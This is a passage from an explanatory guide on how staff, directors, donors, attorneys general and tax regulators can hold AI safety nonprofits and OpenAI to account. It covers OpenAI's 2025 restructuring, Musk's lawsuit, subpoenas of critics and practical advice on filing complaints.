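An investigator who works 80 hours at $500 an hour would cost $40,000. That is under 2% of a ten-person group's budget of $2.3 million, but nearly 6% of the $700,000 that a three-person group might spend. Funders could pay for a shared list of investigators and let a nonprofit's independent directors choose from it, so that the smallest groups do not have to ask a friend to investigate.

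The evidence may also be inconclusive. Suppose the investigator finds that the founder pressed the researcher for a relationship, but cannot establish why he removed her from the paper. The committee should act on the first finding and say that the evidence did not establish the second allegation, without calling it false. If he keeps his job, someone else should supervise the researcher and write her references, and two outside scientists should use the paper's editing history to decide whether she should be listed as an author.

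## What staff, members, regulators and courts can enforce

If a board refuses to investigate its founder, only a few people have the legal power to step in, and most of them are state officials with thousands of other charities to supervise.

### Staff

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, mostly regulates publicly traded companies, but two of its provisions also apply to nonprofits. Section 1107 makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving federal law enforcement truthful information about a possible federal offence. Section 802 makes it a crime to destroy or falsify documents to obstruct a federal investigation. A founder who deletes messages to obstruct an IRS investigation could therefore go to prison, even if the conduct under investigation was legal.

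Only prosecutors can enforce these provisions, so a dismissed employee cannot use them to get their job back. Section 1107 does not cover complaints to the board, a funder or a journalist. Much of what goes wrong at a research group, such as hiding null results, is not a federal offence.

Other laws protect some staff who report wrongdoing. Since 2019, US tax law has barred employers from punishing staff who report suspected tax violations to the IRS or a supervisor. Employees who win a retaliation claim can get reinstatement and double back pay. The law covers many complaints about insiders paying themselves too much. California also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency or to a manager who can investigate. British law protects workers who make certain disclosures to their employer or the Charity Commission, but it generally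 doesn't protect volunteers.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, added whistleblower protections at large AI companies. An outside evaluator's staff embedded at Anthropic may have the same access as Anthropic's employees but lack their protection under that law, because they work for the evaluator. The access agreement should therefore state that evaluators can report dangers to regulators.

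Company employees also have reason to worry. In October 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. Their letter put pressure on him but could not compel him to act.

### Members and individual directors

Voting members have the strongest rights of anyone outside the board, but most AI safety nonprofits have no voting members. In California, members can inspect the accounts and minutes for a purpose related to their membership, and twenty of them can ask a court to remove a director for fraud or gross abuse of authority. In a British charitable company, members can remove a director by a simple majority, and 5% of them can force the board to call a meeting.

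Under California law, even a single director can inspect every record and sue over a breach of charitable trust, which broadly means using the charity's assets for something other than its purposes. On the five-seat board described earlier, the retired hospital administrator could lose a vote four to one and still take the founder to court. The other four could decline to re-elect the administrator, but in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) the state's Supreme Court held that a director who loses their seat during such a case can continue it. The main obstacle is cost, because an unpaid director may have to hire a lawyer while the founder uses the charity's.

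### Donors

A funder can enforce the terms of a written grant agreement and little else. Suppose it gives a group $500,000 for research on monitoring AI agents, and the group spends $200,000 of that on a policy office. If the agreement requires the group to return misspent money, the funder can sue for the $200,000. The funder cannot make the group do better research or replace its founder, but it can refuse to renew the grant, which is usually a bigger threat than a lawsuit.

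A funder may be unable to enforce a grant restriction in court unless the grant agreement gives it that right. The Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in medical fields and later sued, alleging that the university had moved the money into its general funds after closing its nursing school. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved a right to enforce the restriction. Some other courts have been more favorable to donors, but a funder can avoid the question by adding a paragraph to its agreement that reserves this right.

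### Why it is usually the attorney general

To bring a case, a person needs standing, which normally means that the defendant has harmed them individually. Charities exist for the public, so a badly run charity usually harms nobody in particular. If everyone could sue, a small research group might spend its budget fighting people who dislike its conclusions. US states therefore leave most enforcement to the attorney general, who acts for the public. For OpenAI, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

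An attorney general can demand records, sue to recover money and ask a court to remove directors. More than one state's attorney general may have jurisdiction over the same charity. California's supervises charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state, including many AI safety groups that work in Berkeley or San Francisco. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue in the attorney general's name, but seldom does. In England and Wales, a "person interested" in a charity can sue over how it is run, but first needs permission from the Charity Commission or the High Court.

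Leaving enforcement to the attorney general protects charities from nuisance suits, but if the attorney general does nothing, no one else may be able to act. In 2016, researchers at the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted only about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities in the state offices that answered their survey. Offices with so few staff will naturally put fake cancer charities ahead of a research group with a weak board.

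### The IRS and the Charity Commission

The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption, but that punishes the charity's staff and beneficiaries along with the person at fault. It can also tax overpaid insiders directly. If a founder's company charges the charity $300,000 a year for computing worth $200,000, the founder owes a 25% tax on the $100,000 excess, or $25,000, and has to repay the excess with interest. A founder who does not repay in time owes a further 200% tax, or $200,000. Directors who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10% of the excess between them.

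The IRS rarely examines exempt organizations' returns. In 2013 it examined 0.7% of them, according to the Government Accountability Office. Most charities that lose their exemption lose it automatically, for failing to file for three years in a row.

The Charity Commission can demand information, freeze bank accounts, suspend or remove trustees and appoint a manager to run a charity. It oversees about 170,000 charities and in a typical year opens a formal inquiry into fewer than one in a thousand. It opened one into Effective Ventures because the charity had received millions from FTX, and most small charities will not be in that position.

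### OpenAI's restructuring

The largest test of charity law in AI involved OpenAI, which develops frontier models, but the same rules apply to a ten-person research group. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of its business. A new for-profit public benefit corporation would run everything, while the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and fund projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

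Both attorneys general were already investigating. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened its review that October. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, a campaign called Not For Private Gain, whose organizers included a former OpenAI employee, sent both attorneys general an open letter against the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It continued to dispute the criticism, arguing in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

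The attorneys general spent months negotiating the details and agreed in October 2025 not to object. The table compares the first plan with the result, using the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Subject | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the company's directors | The nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's vote. | The nonprofit alone appoints them and can remove them. |
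| Safety decisions | Directors at best balance the mission against profit. | Directors may consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can halt a model's release. |
| Directors on the nonprofit's board only | No requirement | At least two within a year, including the safety committee's chair |
| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
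| Attorneys general | Almost no oversight of the business | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a sale of control or a change of mission |

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. The nonprofit lost its right to profits above a cap and its special authority over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit's right to extra shares could also tempt it to favour speed over caution.

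The biggest weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if its own directors would be dismissing themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year later, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. Delaware's terms clearly allow a new appointee to fill that seat, but California's terms call for "at least one current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which might have meant moving someone off the company's board.

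The critics also describe a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras as part of a pattern of self-dealing, because Altman and two other OpenAI leaders owned shares in Cerebras. Owning shares does not make the contract improper, but the attorneys general could reasonably ask who approved it and whether the price was fair. California's memorandum binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, so anyone else who suspects a breach, including the critics, has to persuade the attorney general to act.

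### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk had a better claim to standing than most critics because he had given OpenAI $38 million. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. According to Fortune (2026), he sought to undo the for-profit conversion and have $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

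In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed, so the court never decided who was right. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that he filed four years after his last donation. *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long* reports that Musk promised to appeal and complained that the decision gave people "a free license to loot charities" if they kept quiet for a few years.

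Donors may not learn of a breach until their own time to sue has run out, but California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case. A donor who suspects a breach may want to write to the attorney general early and get legal advice about their own deadline at the same time.

### What the law achieved and what publicity achieved

Every binding term of OpenAI's restructuring came from the law. OpenAI needed the two state attorneys general not to object, because SoftBank had made a large part of its planned investment conditional on the restructuring. This gave the attorneys general unusual leverage, and Delaware had the resources to hire an investment bank to check the financial terms. Regulators lack this leverage over an ordinary charity that needs nothing from them.

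The effect of publicity is harder to isolate. The open letters did not start the investigations. Delaware's was already six months old when they appeared, and California's was older. Delaware credits OpenAI's May retreat to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general, though an attorney general's office has a reason to credit itself. The letters supplied legal arguments and made it harder for elected officials to settle quietly for less. Publicity alone would probably have won only a promise that OpenAI could later drop, but without it the attorneys general might have won less.

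Attorneys general can also use laws other than charity law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after security breaches involving the company's agents. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing models without adequate safeguards, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also objects to OpenAI's safety claims. An AI safety nonprofit that exaggerated its results to raise money could face a similar accusation of deceiving the public.

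### When OpenAI subpoenaed its critics

In a US federal lawsuit, a party's lawyers can send a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, to a person or organization outside the case without asking the judge first. In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized it.

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that he learned of his subpoena on 19 August, when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In his account, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill.

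OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a way to preserve evidence. According to The Decoder, he argued that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that serving papers through a sheriff is standard procedure.

Some of this is reasonable. If a competitor secretly pays a charity to attack a company in court, the company is entitled to find out, and a charity that demands transparency from others should be ready to say who funds it. But OpenAI could have asked whether Musk had paid or directed each group. Instead it asked The Midas Project for all its communications with journalists, among other things. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a broad request heavily burdens a one-person organization and gives its sources reason to fear talking to it.

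A nonprofit that receives a subpoena should immediately stop deleting anything, call a lawyer and note the deadline for objecting. In a federal case, that deadline is 14 days after service or the compliance date, whichever comes first. The nonprofit can object to requests that are too broad, and the sender then has to ask a judge to enforce them. Offering to answer a narrow question about funding is often a good first reply, because the sender then has to justify the rest.

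### Official inquiries in 2026

Several politicians asked for investigations into who pays for opposition to AI. In June the Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI about foreign influence and "billionaire-backed activism" aimed at slowing American AI development and blocking data centers, according to Grant County Beat. In July six House members asked the Justice Department to look into AI advocacy with foreign links, and asked whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). In September House Republicans urged the IRS to investigate tax-exempt groups they linked to China (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

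These inquiries were mainly about data centers and alleged Chinese money. The July letter names no AI safety research group, but a phrase like "slowing American AI development" could easily describe PauseAI, and others want investigators to look at groups closer to AI safety research. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan advocacy report from Bull Moose Project, accuses Coefficient Giving's founder Dustin Moskovitz and other donors of using front groups, and lists the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute among those groups.

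Supporters of such inquiries can fairly say that tax exemption is a public subsidy and that voters should know if a foreign government is paying to influence a debate. Brett Guthrie, the Energy and Commerce chair, said that "Americans deserve to know who is bankrolling" the campaign against data centers (The Washington Times, 2026). Critics fear that officials will use the same powers against groups they disagree with. In a 2026 letter, senators objected to Treasury officials' reported plans to target left-leaning nonprofits before the midterm elections (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They pointed out that federal law makes it a crime for senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

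An accusation can also do damage before anyone proves it. After the Justice Department charged the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, with fraud, several managers of donor-advised funds stopped letting account holders give to it. In *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, Simani (2026) found that these managers apply their rules inconsistently and often give charities no explanation. An AI safety group that receives much of its money through such funds could lose that money the same way.

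In a fair inquiry, officials name a suspected violation and request the records that would confirm or refute it. If they request everything a group has said to lawmakers, or would not send the same letter to a group with the opposite opinion, the group has good reason to suspect that its views are the real target.

Democrats gain the power to issue congressional subpoenas on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects investigation plans on subjects such as AI companies, chips, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. Nonprofits that work with those companies could still have to hand over documents.

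### Where to take a suspicion

An outsider usually cannot sue, so the practical question is who can act and what would persuade them. The table covers three common suspicions.

| Suspicion | Write to | Evidence to send | What to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Self-dealing:** an insider profits from a deal with the charity. | An independent director first, then the attorney general and the IRS (Form 13909), or the Charity Commission | The deal, its date and price, the insider's tie, a market price for comparison, and the relevant pages of the Form 990 | A director may answer within weeks. Regulators may take a year or more and often tell the complainant nothing. |
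| **Broken grant condition:** the charity spent restricted money on something else. | The funder, and the fiscal sponsor if there is one; the attorney general if the money came from many small donors | The grant's stated purpose beside the accounts, job adverts or reports that show where the money went | The funder will probably ask for an explanation, then withhold the next payment or ask for money back. A lawsuit is unlikely. |
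| **Captured board:** the directors will not oppose the founder. | The largest funders and any director with no tie to the founder | A list of directors' ties, several years of Form 990s, and one decision that the board should have questioned | Regulators will usually decline, because a weak board is not illegal in itself. A funder can make new directors a condition of its next grant. |

The letter should fit on one page and cover the best-documented incident. An official can check a claim like "The charity paid the founder's company $300,000 in 2025, and Schedule L does not mention it", but not "The founder treats the charity as a personal fiefdom". The writer should separate documented facts from suspicions and mention any innocent explanation they know of. For example, the payment might appear in the next year's return because the charity's tax year ends in June.

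Writing to a director before filing a complaint gives the charity a chance to correct a mistake, and an unanswered letter is useful evidence later. Thirty days is long enough to wait for a reply. The complainant should skip this step if the directors are themselves under suspicion or if someone might destroy records. In the United States, the complaint should go to the attorney general of the state where the charity operates, with a copy to the attorney general of the state where it is incorporated, if different.

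An employee should talk to a lawyer before copying any documents, because whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. Someone who received documents in confidence from an AI company faces extra risk and should not send them to a funder or reporter without legal advice.

If the regulator does not act, the writer can send the same page to the charity's funders and to a journalist. Funders can respond faster than a court and do not need to prove that anyone broke the law.
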